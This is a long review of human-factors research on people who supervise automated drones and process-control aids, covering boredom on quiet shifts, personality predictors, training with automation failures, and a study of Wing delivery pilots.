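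## Boredom, personality and stress on long quiet shifts

Supervisors have less to do as automation becomes more reliable. Shifts on the Predator can last up to 12 hours, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, and operators spend most of that time watching and waiting. Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less and kept people busy, so the traits that predicted performance in them may not matter on a shift when almost nothing happens.

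### Four hours with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports a four-hour experiment on a slowed-down version of the MIT simulator. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. Operators had only four targets to find, and a new one became detectable each hour. The planner prompted operators for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

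Hart, whose thesis describes the experiment in detail, tested 39 people but lost the data from nine of them to software failures. The other 30 were 19 men and 11 women with an average age of 23. They sat in groups of three in a mock control room, each with their own vehicles, and could talk, eat, read, or use their phones and the internet. Each participant earned $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

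The researchers found from video recordings that people spent 34% of the time focused on the simulation, 22% watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44% not watching it at all. Focus declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

The required tasks took up only 1.9% of the time, but operators were busy for 11.4% of it. Operators prompted every 10 minutes were no busier overall than those prompted every 30, so they apparently made work for themselves. Busier operators did better at finding and destroying targets, but their vehicles tracked targets less consistently and they answered chat questions less accurately.

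Cummings and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours. Read literally, this means people responded faster even as their attention drifted, perhaps because they had practised. But the researchers mention the decline in attention in the same sentence, so they may have meant that reactions got slower. Any trend would be hard to measure, since some people had only two replanning prompts an hour.

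### How the best performers paid attention

Hart ranked people by how quickly and completely they found and destroyed targets. The table shows how the top eight spent their time.

| Rank | Focused | Watching while doing something else | Distracted | Busy with tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
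| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |
| All 30 people | 34% | 22% | 44% | 11% |

The winner was a 19-year-old student who hardly spoke. The runner-up, a 28-year-old man, spent about two hours arguing about politics with his back to the screen, but turned round to check it about 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with used these pauses to look at her own laptop, and did not make the top eight.

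Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. They report that four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. Hart's table shows three, so Cummings and colleagues probably scored performance or attention slightly differently.

The runner-up's strategy suited this task. Someone who checks the screen 42 times an hour at regular intervals looks every 86 seconds and notices a new event after 43 seconds on average. Each target was available for at least an hour, so a 43-second delay made almost no difference. The same delay could be far too long if two drones were about to collide.

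It is also doubtful that switching set the best performers apart. Hart counted checks only for the runner-up, so people who did badly may have checked just as often. The top eight were distracted 41% of the time, hardly less than the overall average. Focus correlated with performance at 0.37, but this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Scores depended on finding four targets and destroying two, so a few lucky glances could have moved someone well up the ranking.

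The laboratory then tried to prompt people to switch. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students work two four-hour sessions, one of them with chimes whose frequency rose and fell in a cycle modelled on the runner-up's behaviour. The chimes did not improve performance, and some participants found it confusing to be reminded to watch a screen they were already watching. The students were distracted only 12% of the time, and Mkrtchyan calls them exceptional performers in *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*, so the experiment could not show much about people who struggle to concentrate. The chimes did seem to affect the most distracted student, though a single case is weak evidence.

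The results for distraction were less favourable in a third experiment. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, had 36 people monitor a simulated nuclear reactor for four hours and deal with one alarm. Half of them could use the internet, phones and books. Eight of these 18 cleared the alarm, compared with 14 of the 18 who had no such distractions (p = 0.046).

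The researchers decided who had distractions, so this study is better evidence about the effect of distractions than Hart's ranking, in which people chose how to spend their time. The reactor task was also harder, because clearing the alarm meant following a written procedure designed to take about 20 minutes, whereas a glance was enough to notice a new target. This fits a finding in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, an MIT thesis, that reduced attention does more harm when the task is difficult. Oddly, the time people spent distracted before the alarm did not predict how they handled it. Perhaps the phones and laptops hurt performance by interrupting people during the procedure.

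### Gaming, boredom proneness and conscientiousness

Ten of Hart's 30 participants played video games at least once a week. Compared with equally busy non-gamers, these gamers were slower to destroy hostile targets or destroyed fewer of them, a difference of about a quarter of the scale (p = 0.038). Hart suggests that games had conditioned the gamers to need constant stimulation.

This is only a hint that gamers do worse on quiet shifts. Gaming did not predict how well people found or tracked targets. If gaming had no effect on any of the three scores, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result. Hart also dropped predictors that didn't help and refitted the equations, which tends to make the remaining p-values too low. Two thirds of the sample were non-gamers, so it means little that six of the top eight were too. The explanation depends on gamers being more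 bored or distracted, which Hart did not test.

Shooter players also had no real advantage in the quiet two-hour experiment by Wohleber et al. Even together, the two results are too weak to justify rejecting gamers.

A study by Mkrtchyan and colleagues leaves open whether a questionnaire on boredom proneness, the tendency to get bored easily, could help select people for this work. They found no significant correlation between their nine students' scores and performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score. But with nine people, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the questionnaire could be a useful predictor even without a significant result. Most of the students also had low scores, which left little variation to study.

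Conscientiousness has slightly more support. According to MIT News, it was common among the best performers in the four-hour experiment, though the article does not report how common it was among the others. Among Mkrtchyan's nine students, it was marginally related to performance in the session without chimes. Cummings speculated to MIT News that conscientious people might be good at watching a nuclear reactor but might hesitate to fire a weapon. That hesitation would not matter for unarmed vehicles.

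None of the five main personality traits, including conscientiousness, predicted performance among Wohleber's 131 participants. A sample that size would probably have detected a correlation of 0.25, but could have missed a weaker one. Conscientiousness did predict Air Force job ratings over three years, perhaps because people have more chances on the job than in a laboratory session to show that they prepare properly and follow procedures.

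### Predicting stress and predicting performance

Psychologists distinguish traits, which are fairly stable, from states, which describe how someone feels at the time. In Wohleber's experiment, states such as distress predicted performance, but traits did not. Accuracy on the tank task fell over the two hours, especially with the less reliable aid. People also followed the aid's advice on that task less often over time, although one theory is that tired people rely on automation more to save effort.

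These results are of little use to employers when hiring. Someone may feel distressed at the end of a session because it went badly. An applicant's mood at an interview is also a poor guide to their mood at the end of a night shift a year later.

Traits are more useful for predicting who will become distressed. Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues (2019), in *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors*, studied hardiness and grit. Hardiness combines commitment, a sense of control and a liking for challenge, while grit is the capacity to sustain effort and interest. In short trials, 68 students directed two simulated aircraft around hazards to photograph targets. In one trial, they received a message every 30 seconds, about two thirds of them critical, such as "You are not meeting expectations", however well they were doing. In another, they managed six aircraft.

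Hardier students became less distressed under criticism (−0.39) and, to a lesser extent, with six aircraft (−0.25). Those with more grit became less distressed with six aircraft (−0.35), but grit did not significantly predict distress under criticism (−0.16). Students who took criticism calmly were hardly more likely than others to stay calm with six aircraft. An employer hiring people who "handle stress well" would therefore have to decide which kind of stress the job involves.

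Matthews and colleagues did not test whether hardiness or grit predicted performance. Even if distress harms performance, the link between these traits and performance is likely to be weak. If distress correlated with performance at −0.30, and hardiness helped only by reducing distress, with which it correlated at −0.39, then hardiness would correlate with performance at about 0.12 (−0.39 × −0.30). Hardiness might still be worth measuring if distressed employees fall ill or resign. But the trials lasted no more than ten minutes and kept people occupied, so they provide little evidence about coping with monotony. The students were slightly more engaged in the trial with six aircraft than in the easier trial before it, whereas one would expect engagement to fall on a dull shift.

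### Choosing people or changing the shift

The best argument for selection is how much people differed under the same dull conditions. In Hart's experiment, more than a third of participants destroyed both hostile targets, while five destroyed none. Both the highest and the lowest scores came from the quiet version of the task rather than the busier one. If the same people do well on every quiet shift, an employer would gain a lot by finding them.

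Each of Hart's participants worked only one session, so it is unclear whether they would perform similarly on another. If performance varies between shifts, that limits how well any test can predict the score from a single shift. For example, if scores from two shifts correlated at 0.25, even a perfect measure of the underlying ability would correlate at only √0.25 = 0.50 with the score from one shift. Researchers should therefore have the same people work several quiet shifts before looking for traits that predict performance.

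Changing the conditions can have a large effect on everyone. In Thornburg's experiment, removing distractions raised the success rate from 44% to 78%. According to Taylor and Russell's tables, an employer would need a test with a validity of 0.50 and five applicants for every vacancy to get a similar improvement by selection, from 50% to 78%. No trait in this section has come close to that validity on a long shift. But the true benefit of removing distractions is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 63 percentage points, and people without phones or books still found other things to look at around the laboratory. Strict rules against distractions could also make a tedious job harder to staff.

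The case for shorter shifts is plausible but less well tested. Thornburg and colleagues triggered the alarm after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and 92%, 58% and 33% of people cleared it, respectively. They suggest shorter shifts or frequent breaks, although they did not test breaks. The last group also had only 30 minutes before the experiment ended, while people who cleared the alarm took 51 minutes on average, so the time limit may explain much of the drop.

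Giving operators something useful to do may also help. Wohleber et al. describe two earlier experiments on detecting threats to uncrewed aircraft. In Gunn and colleagues' experiment, detection got worse over about half an hour. In Parsons and colleagues' experiment, participants could destroy each threat with the mouse once they spotted it, and detection did not get worse. Busywork would be a poor substitute, since Hart's busier operators tracked targets less well.

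Carmakers face the same problem with drivers who have to watch a car that mostly drives itself. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted recommendations from influential research on human supervision of automation into six groups:

| Approach | Share of studies recommending it |
|---|---|
| Avoid having a person supervise | Under about 5% |
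| Reduce the time or the range of situations they supervise | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels to them | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | About 50% |
| Design the system to support attention and understanding | About 70% or more |
| Use information from the task and surroundings | About 70% or more |

The percentages show what researchers recommend, which may differ from what works. The survey also groups selection with training and rewards, so it does not show how many studies recommend selection itself. Selection is more practical for a drone company, which can choose its staff, than for a carmaker, which has little control over who buys its cars.

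The review *Boredom in the Workplace* concludes that selection and better design could reduce boredom, and calls for more realistic experiments. For now, an employer has better reason to change the shifts than to screen applicants for grit or boredom proneness. To test shorter shifts, it could randomly assign crews to two-hour or four-hour shifts, insert simulated faults at the same points in each, and compare how many faults the crews catch. If some people kept missing faults even on the short shifts, their records would be a better basis for selection than a questionnaire.

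## Training operators for automation that makes mistakes

The more reliable the automation, the longer a new supervisor waits to see it fail. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong and a supervisor handles 50 a day, about 37% of new supervisors will not have encountered a wrong recommendation after 20 working days (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the others will have encountered their first one on the job. An employer can prepare people by teaching them to do the automated task themselves, so that they recognise a bad answer, or by letting them experience failures in a simulator.

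### Learning the task that the automation performs

Employers often hope to save on training when they add automation. Cummings divides an operator's work into skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. According to Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, automation is best suited to skills and rules, such as holding a drone at a steady altitude, while people are better at work that needs knowledge and expertise. A course could skip joystick training and start with decisions, but someone who has never searched an aerial image may find it hard to tell when software has searched one badly.

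*The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether operators can do without the underlying skill. People with different amounts of training and automation searched for targets in images from uncrewed aircraft. At the lowest level of automation, they searched the images themselves. At the highest, a program showed them its best guess at a target, which was occasionally wrong.

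Skill training did not affect search time. Novices who had practised the skill and then used the automated search misclassified more targets, which the researchers took as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators misclassified significantly fewer targets when the program was wrong.

The result for novices is surprising. Perhaps they learned from practice how hard it is to search images and became more willing to leave the task to the program. Or a short course may have made them confident enough to decide quickly without giving them the skill to decide well. The result could also be due to chance, and the study needs to be repeated before anyone drops skill training because of it.

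A higher number of misclassifications is also weak evidence of automation bias. Suppose a program labels 100 images and gets 10 wrong. An operator who accepts every label makes 10 errors, all on the images the program got wrong. An operator who ignores the program and judges each image with 90% accuracy also makes about 10 errors, but only about one of them is on those images. The first operator needs practice checking the program, and the second needs practice recognising targets.

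The finding about experienced operators is more informative because it concerns cases where the program was wrong. But the researchers could not assign experience at random, and people who gain a lot of it may have been more able from the start. Even if experience helps, a few hours of skill training may not replace it.

Extra training also gave a disappointing result in a related experiment at Duke. *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* (Kim, 2018) compared three groups on a drone inspection task. A group with additional training did unexpectedly badly, and Kim concluded that extra training can degrade existing skills. One possible reason is mode confusion, where an operator who has learned several ways to control a drone loses track of which one is active.

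Automation can also interfere with learning to fly by hand. In an experiment on a Predator simulator, half the trainees had automated help with some basic manoeuvres. They later did worse than the others on a landing test that was new to everyone. A set of three experiments, *Engagement and not workload is implicated in automation-induced learning deficiencies*, attributes such problems to trainees being less engaged rather than having less work. If so, instructors could keep the automation on but have trainees predict what it will do next.

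Supervisors who rarely work by hand may struggle when they have to. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 students manage faults in a simulated life-support system, either by hand or with one of three aids. The most automated aid carried out the whole repair once the operator agreed to it. Students who had used it had trouble going back to manual work, but students were about equally likely to accept wrong advice from all three aids.

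### Practice with missed alarms

The same life-support simulation provides the clearest evidence on practising with failures. It represents a spacecraft cabin, not a fleet of vehicles, but the operator's role is similar. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. A software aid then gives an alarm, a diagnosis and a suggested fix. Operators can check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so researchers can tell from the clicks what operators looked at.

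In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following instructions. On the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults without a diagnostic aid. On the second, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

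For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout practice. For the others, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults. To make sure these students noticed the missed alarms, the researchers had them write down every fault and gave them feedback every 20 minutes.

All the students then worked with the aid for another 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

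| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

(The last row gives the figure for both groups together, because they hardly differed.)

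The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. Even with so few people, chance would rarely produce such a large difference (p < 0.01). The warning alone had little effect. Similarly, in Clare's experiment, the effect of reading other users' comments soon wore off.

By the second missed fault, the group that had only been warned did almost as well as the group that had practiced. They had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned from practice. Practice is therefore useful because it lets operators experience their first failure in a classroom, where nobody gets hurt.

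### Checking more and catching a different failure

Practice with missed alarms made people check the system more while the aid gave no alarm, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and 17 of the 23 people accepted the wrong diagnosis. They seem to have learned that the aid might miss a fault, but not that it might misdiagnose one.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave some trainees wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during practice. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that the aid could fail. But they did not check the system more when the aid reported nothing.

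Manzey and colleagues report that about 21% of the people in that experiment, or five of 24, accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. This is far below the 74% in the experiment with missed alarms, but practice can't explain the whole difference. Even if all five were in the half without practice, only about 42% of that half would have made the error. The wrong diagnosis was probably easier to spot in this experiment. If an instructor tests trainees on a single planted error, the results may therefore depend more on how hard that error is to spot than on the trainees' skill.

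A 2016 experiment, also on simulated process control, added a week's delay between training and testing. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours in three groups. One group's aid was fully reliable, another's sometimes missed faults, and the third's sometimes misdiagnosed them. In the test, all three groups worked for three hours with an aid that made both kinds of error. Participants whose training aid had missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Across the groups, over-reliance caused far more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

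These results suggest a risk in training people on only one type of failure. A trainee who has learned to watch for missed alarms may feel well prepared and then believe every alarm the aid raises, including false ones. The experiments do not show that this happens, but an employer can avoid the risk by covering both missed and false alarms in training.

More checking also doesn't guarantee that people catch an error. In the experiment with missed alarms, students who noticed the first missed fault had not checked significantly more beforehand than those who overlooked it. But students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked more on the earlier faults, looking at 89% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, compared with 49% for students who accepted the wrong one. Even so, about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

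Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, investigated how people can look at the right readings and still accept a wrong diagnosis. They trained 88 engineering students to find faults by hand and tested them before letting them use an automated diagnostic aid. The aid then gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. It gave all of the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, after it had been right either 5 or 20 times in a row. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

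| Time with the aid | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes (5 correct diagnoses) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| About two hours (20 correct diagnoses) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an earlier failure reduced the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5% (p < 0.03). Most of that difference comes from the shorter session. After two hours, the groups differed by one person, so there is little evidence that the benefit lasts that long, but the numbers are also too small to show that it fades.

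People who had experienced a failure kept checking more throughout the longer session. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for people who had not. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure, then partly recovered as the aid kept being right.

Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings and five had. The researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five who had checked them seem not to have taken in what they looked at, though software that counts clicks would have recorded them as careful operators. Instructors could catch this problem by occasionally pausing an exercise and asking trainees what a reading means and whether it supports the recommendation.

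*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on over-reliance, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey wrote the review with Raja Parasuraman, so its authors knew about the experiments with practice failures. The review's conclusion and the experimental results are compatible if training reduces these errors without eliminating them. Where a single error could be catastrophic, the employer would still need another safeguard, such as a second person or an independent system to check the decision.

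### From one control room to several aircraft

Nobody seems to have repeated these training experiments with people who supervise several drones, robots or cars, even in 2025 or 2026. Most participants in the life-support experiments were engineering students in their twenties, and they could verify most diagnoses by checking two to four readings. If a vehicle planner leaves out a remote corner of the map, the plan is poor, but no single reading would prove it wrong.

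A supervisor of several vehicles also has to work out which of them to distrust. In Shaw (2022), *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, 161 students supervised four simulated aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves to targets and labelled each one as friendly or hostile, and the students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before accepting the label. Some students had four aircraft that always labelled targets correctly, while the others had one that was correct only 70% of the time.

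Half of the students knew each aircraft's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every decision. When one aircraft was unreliable, these students trusted it less than the other three, while the rest of the students trusted all four about equally. The informed students' decisions were only slightly more accurate. Because they got both the accuracy figures and the feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped.

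In the life-support results, people distrusted one function of an aid while relying on another, probably because raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault are visibly different jobs, whereas Shaw's four aircraft did the same job in the same way. A course for fleet supervisors may therefore have to teach when a fault in one vehicle is a reason to distrust the others and when it is not. A camera fault on one drone is no reason to distrust the rest, but a software error could well affect every drone with the same software.

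Ordinary practice with a fleet is useful, but it does not prepare operators for the automation's mistakes. In *Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models* (2017), people who controlled simulated drones got better with practice at estimating battery life, which is part of situation awareness, and found the work less demanding. If the software is always right during practice, however, people can become more efficient while learning to check it less.

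### Practising where to put attention

According to the 2010 review, operators are most likely to over-rely on automation when other tasks compete for their attention, which is a reason to train them to divide it well. Variable-priority training teaches this by having learners favour different tasks in turn, as in the attention training with *Space Fortress*. A trainee with a dozen drones might favour checking target labels for ten minutes, then favour watching for aircraft that leave their routes, and then treat both equally. After each round, the instructor shows the trainee their scores on both tasks.

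Suppose a trainee gets these results, with invented numbers:

| Share of attention on labels | Wrong labels caught, out of 10 | Off-route aircraft caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 |
| 75% | 8 | 5 |

Moving from 25% to 50% catches three more wrong labels and loses one more aircraft, while moving from 50% to 75% catches one more wrong label and loses three more aircraft. If both errors are equally serious, an even split is best. If a wrong label is five times as serious, 75% is slightly better (8 × 5 + 5 = 45 points, compared with 7 × 5 + 8 = 43). Someone who always practises with the same priorities doesn't learn how the best split depends on them, and will have to guess when the priorities change.

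The evidence that this training helps supervisors is indirect. The Israeli cadets who trained on *Space Fortress* went on to fly aircraft by hand. *Development of Attentional Skills Training for Operators of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research showing that operators can learn to scan displays, set priorities and handle interruptions better. Wickens and colleagues used that research to build a prototype training tool for operators of uncrewed aircraft, with scenarios that adapt to the trainee. Building the tool does not show that it works for people who supervise a fleet.

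A fair test would train two groups for the same number of hours on the same simulator, with the same planted errors. One group would practise with changing priorities and the other with equal priorities throughout. If the first group caught more errors in a new scenario, changing priorities during training would be worth adopting, since it needs no extra equipment and little extra time.

### Designing a course and refreshing it

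Course designers have few examples to follow. In 2019, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues still saw a growing need to define the skills that supervisors of automated systems require (*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). But the experiments do give reasons to choose some kinds of practice over others.

Trainees should do enough of the underlying task to recognise a wrong answer. An employer can test this by showing them a mix of right and wrong automated recommendations and asking which they would reject and why. This test is safer than requiring a fixed number of hours at the controls, given the results of Cummings and Kim. Supervisors who may have to take over a vehicle also need to practise doing so separately and regularly.

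Every important automated function should fail at least once during training, without warning. For a drone fleet, the software might miss an obstacle, mislabel a target, propose a poor route or report the wrong position for an aircraft. The instructor should afterwards explain each failure and what the trainee could have checked to catch it. Most of the software's recommendations should still be correct, or trainees may learn to reject good advice. Once trainees can handle the failures separately, they can practise handling them alongside competing tasks and changing priorities.

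How much checking to teach depends on how much harm an error would do. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong and each check takes 20 seconds, a supervisor spends about five and a half hours checking for every error caught. That time is well spent if it prevents a collision, but hard to justify if it only prevents a late parcel. The employer should tell trainees which recommendations always need a check and which they can usually accept.

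None of these experiments shows that the benefits last for months. The clearest reductions in errors came on the same day as the practice, some within half an hour of the earlier failure. The longest gap between training and testing was a week, in the 2016 experiment, and by the end of that test the training no longer affected how much people trusted the automation.

Employers therefore have no sound basis for choosing an annual refresher over a monthly one. They could find out how soon supervisors need a refresher by randomly assigning them to a surprise simulator test one, three or six months after initial training, with failures they have not seen before. If those tested at three months miss many more errors than those tested at one month, the refresher should come before three months.

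## Supervisors of delivery drones and swarms

Few participants in the experiments described so far had ever supervised a fleet at work. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six people who do that job at Wing, a drone delivery company, perform worse when they have more drones to watch.

### Six pilots and 76 drones

The pilots worked in a Wing training facility with the company's interface and simulator, which covered an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. One screen showed the drones and a text weather report, and the other showed nearby crewed aircraft and a chat channel. The software assigned deliveries and flew the drones. The system lets pilots pause it, which stops further take-offs, or command drones to land immediately. The researchers left landing commands out of the experiment, so a pilot's main decision was whether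 to pause.

Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions on the same day. Quiet ten-minute periods alternated with periods in which one crewed aircraft approached, then two, and finally the weather turned bad. In the first session, pilots had about 30 drones in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 bases. In the second, all six had 24 bases and an average of 76 drones. (The average was about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.)

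Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. An algorithm turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as overload and less than 20 as underload. The researchers also predicted workload with a computer model of the pilots' tasks.

| | First session, 10 bases | First session, 24 bases | Second session, 24 bases |
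|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by the pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |

The model predicted overload in every condition, but the measured workload averaged about 29 whatever the number of drones. For the work of monitoring, the model uses the formula

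w = a × (1 + r × ln n)

where a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones, and r, which the researchers set at 0.5, determines how fast the workload grows. The logarithm makes each extra drone add less than the one before, because people scan a crowded screen efficiently. Going from 30 drones to 76 multiplies the monitoring workload by (1 + 0.5 × 4.33) / (1 + 0.5 × 3.40), or about 1.17.

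The model that predicted overload also predicted that the extra drones would add only about a sixth to the pilots' workload. On the measured workload of 29, that would be about 5 points, which would still leave the pilots far below overload. The experiment shows that the model's workload predictions were much too high overall for this job, but workload could still rise somewhat within the normal range as the fleet grows.

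### Missing the weather report

The clearest lapse came in the last period of the session, when pilots were supposed to pause deliveries after a new weather report appeared about two minutes in. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused them more than two minutes after the report, and three still had not after more than five minutes. At least one pilot was also late in the second session.

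This problem is hard to see in the high awareness scores. The researchers asked 18 questions per session, such as which aircraft was behaving most erratically and whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. In most periods, any aircraft on the screen counted as a correct answer to the question about erratic behaviour, and "no" was the correct answer to the questions about changes. A pilot who named any aircraft and always said "no" would have got at least 14 of the 18 right, or 78%. In the first session, seven of the 12 answers that depended on having responded to the weather were wrong.

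The number of drones probably didn't cause the delays, since pilots did better in the second session, when they had more drones but knew what to expect. The researchers had also replaced the usual weather tools with text on a slide, and they didn't tell the first two pilots when to expect an update, though they told the rest. An alert like the one that helped Porat's operators notice off-route aircraft might solve the problem. An employer should try that before looking for more watchful applicants.

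### Does the number of drones matter?

Six pilots are too few to support Adams and colleagues' claim that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance, particularly as all six had the larger fleet in their second session. Many of them said the start of the experiment felt harder because they didn't know what was coming, and measured workload fell during the first session. Practice could therefore have hidden an increase in workload caused by the extra drones. By the third quiet period, when pilots had settled in, workload averaged about 25 with the smaller fleets and 28 with the larger one. This difference is in the direction the "traditional theory" predicts, though it could easily be due to chance.

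The researchers calculated that six pilots gave them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but that figure applies to an interaction involving repeated measurements of the same people. A simple comparison of six people's averages under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a change about 1.4 times as large as its standard deviation across people, and a lower chance of detecting smaller changes.

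The analysis did find one effect of fleet size. When two crewed aircraft approached, workload rose more with the larger fleet, mostly in the later minutes (p < 0.001), though Adams and colleagues stress that the effect was tiny. The p-value may be too low, because the analysis compares workload second by second, and a person's workload in one second is closely related to their workload in the next.

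Still, fleet size plausibly matters little in this job, because a pilot who can only pause the whole system has the same single decision to make with 76 drones as with 30. Pilots spent 71% of their viewing time across the four displays on the one showing crewed aircraft and only 24% on the one showing their own drones. The pilots in Xu's simulation, by contrast, had to deal with each aircraft that lost its position, and their awareness fell as the fleet grew. Wing's result may therefore hold for systems whose drones rarely need individual help, but not for drone fleets in general.

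Suddenly giving a supervisor many more drones could be a separate problem. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people online seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and people had to name its colour. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the previous clip had shown two drones more or fewer. People were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same size. The researchers acknowledge that software could do this task. But if the result carries over to real fleets, a supervisor taking over a colleague's drones should get them a few at a time, and trainees should practise taking over many at once in case that isn't possible.

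### The second phase and a wildfire simulation

The Wing experiment was meant as a baseline. For a second phase, Adams and colleagues planned to vary factors they expected to affect performance, such as the area's size, drone density and geographic variety. No results from this phase appear to be public. In July 2025, Adams was still presenting the first phase to a group of officials, companies and researchers who work on multi-aircraft operations (m:N Working Group, 2025). Adams said that workload and performance changed with the need to communicate, not with the number of drones.

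*Drones for disaster response*, also from Oregon State University, supports this with a different simulation. Certified pilots supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or retardant on a wildfire. They took radio instructions from an "air boss", confirmed each one aloud, listened to other pilots in the area and rerouted their aircraft to avoid collisions. The pilots managed the four aircraft successfully overall, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at once from distant locations.

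Supervising four aircraft while handling a busy radio may therefore be harder than supervising 76 drones without any conversation, though nobody has compared the two jobs directly. The wildfire job depends on understanding spoken information, which existing military tests did not measure. An employer could test this ability by having applicants listen to recorded instructions while rerouting simulated aircraft. The same test would be less relevant for Wing, whose pilots in this experiment didn't have to speak to anyone.

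### What six pilots can say about selection

All six pilots were men, with an average age of 35.67. They had supervised drones for an average of 3.2 years, and three held a pilot's licence. They averaged 16.3 out of 24 on a working memory test and 4.3 out of 10 on a test of mentally folding paper, scores that Adams and colleagues describe as well within the normal range. They used a computer for about 40 hours a week on average but played video games for only 1.67. Three of the six apparently played no games, because if everyone answered in whole hours, only the answers 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 5 fit that average and its standard deviation of 2.07.

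The pilots show that a person can hold the job without being a keen gamer. But six people are far too few to show whether gamers would do it better, or whether a pilot's licence or an exceptional memory would help.

With six people, a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be significant. If the true correlation between gaming and performance were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it less than one time in ten. Even an observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.52 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to nearly perfect. The same limits apply to memory, spatial ability, age and flying experience. The sample included no women, so the experiment can't test whether performance differs by sex.

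To solve the problem, the researchers would need different measures as well as more pilots. Nearly all the pilots answered nearly all the awareness questions correctly, so there was little variation in scores for any trait to predict. The time each pilot took to pause for bad weather would be a better criterion, because the pilots clearly differed on it. Range restriction is also likely, because Wing had already selected and trained these pilots.

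### Swarm commanders in the field

In a US military research programme, one person commanded even larger groups of vehicles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the programme, OFFSET, in 2017 to develop swarms of air and ground robots that could help infantry in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight* describes its six field exercises with two competing designs. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) presents one team's system, which was designed to let a single operator command more than 150 vehicles.

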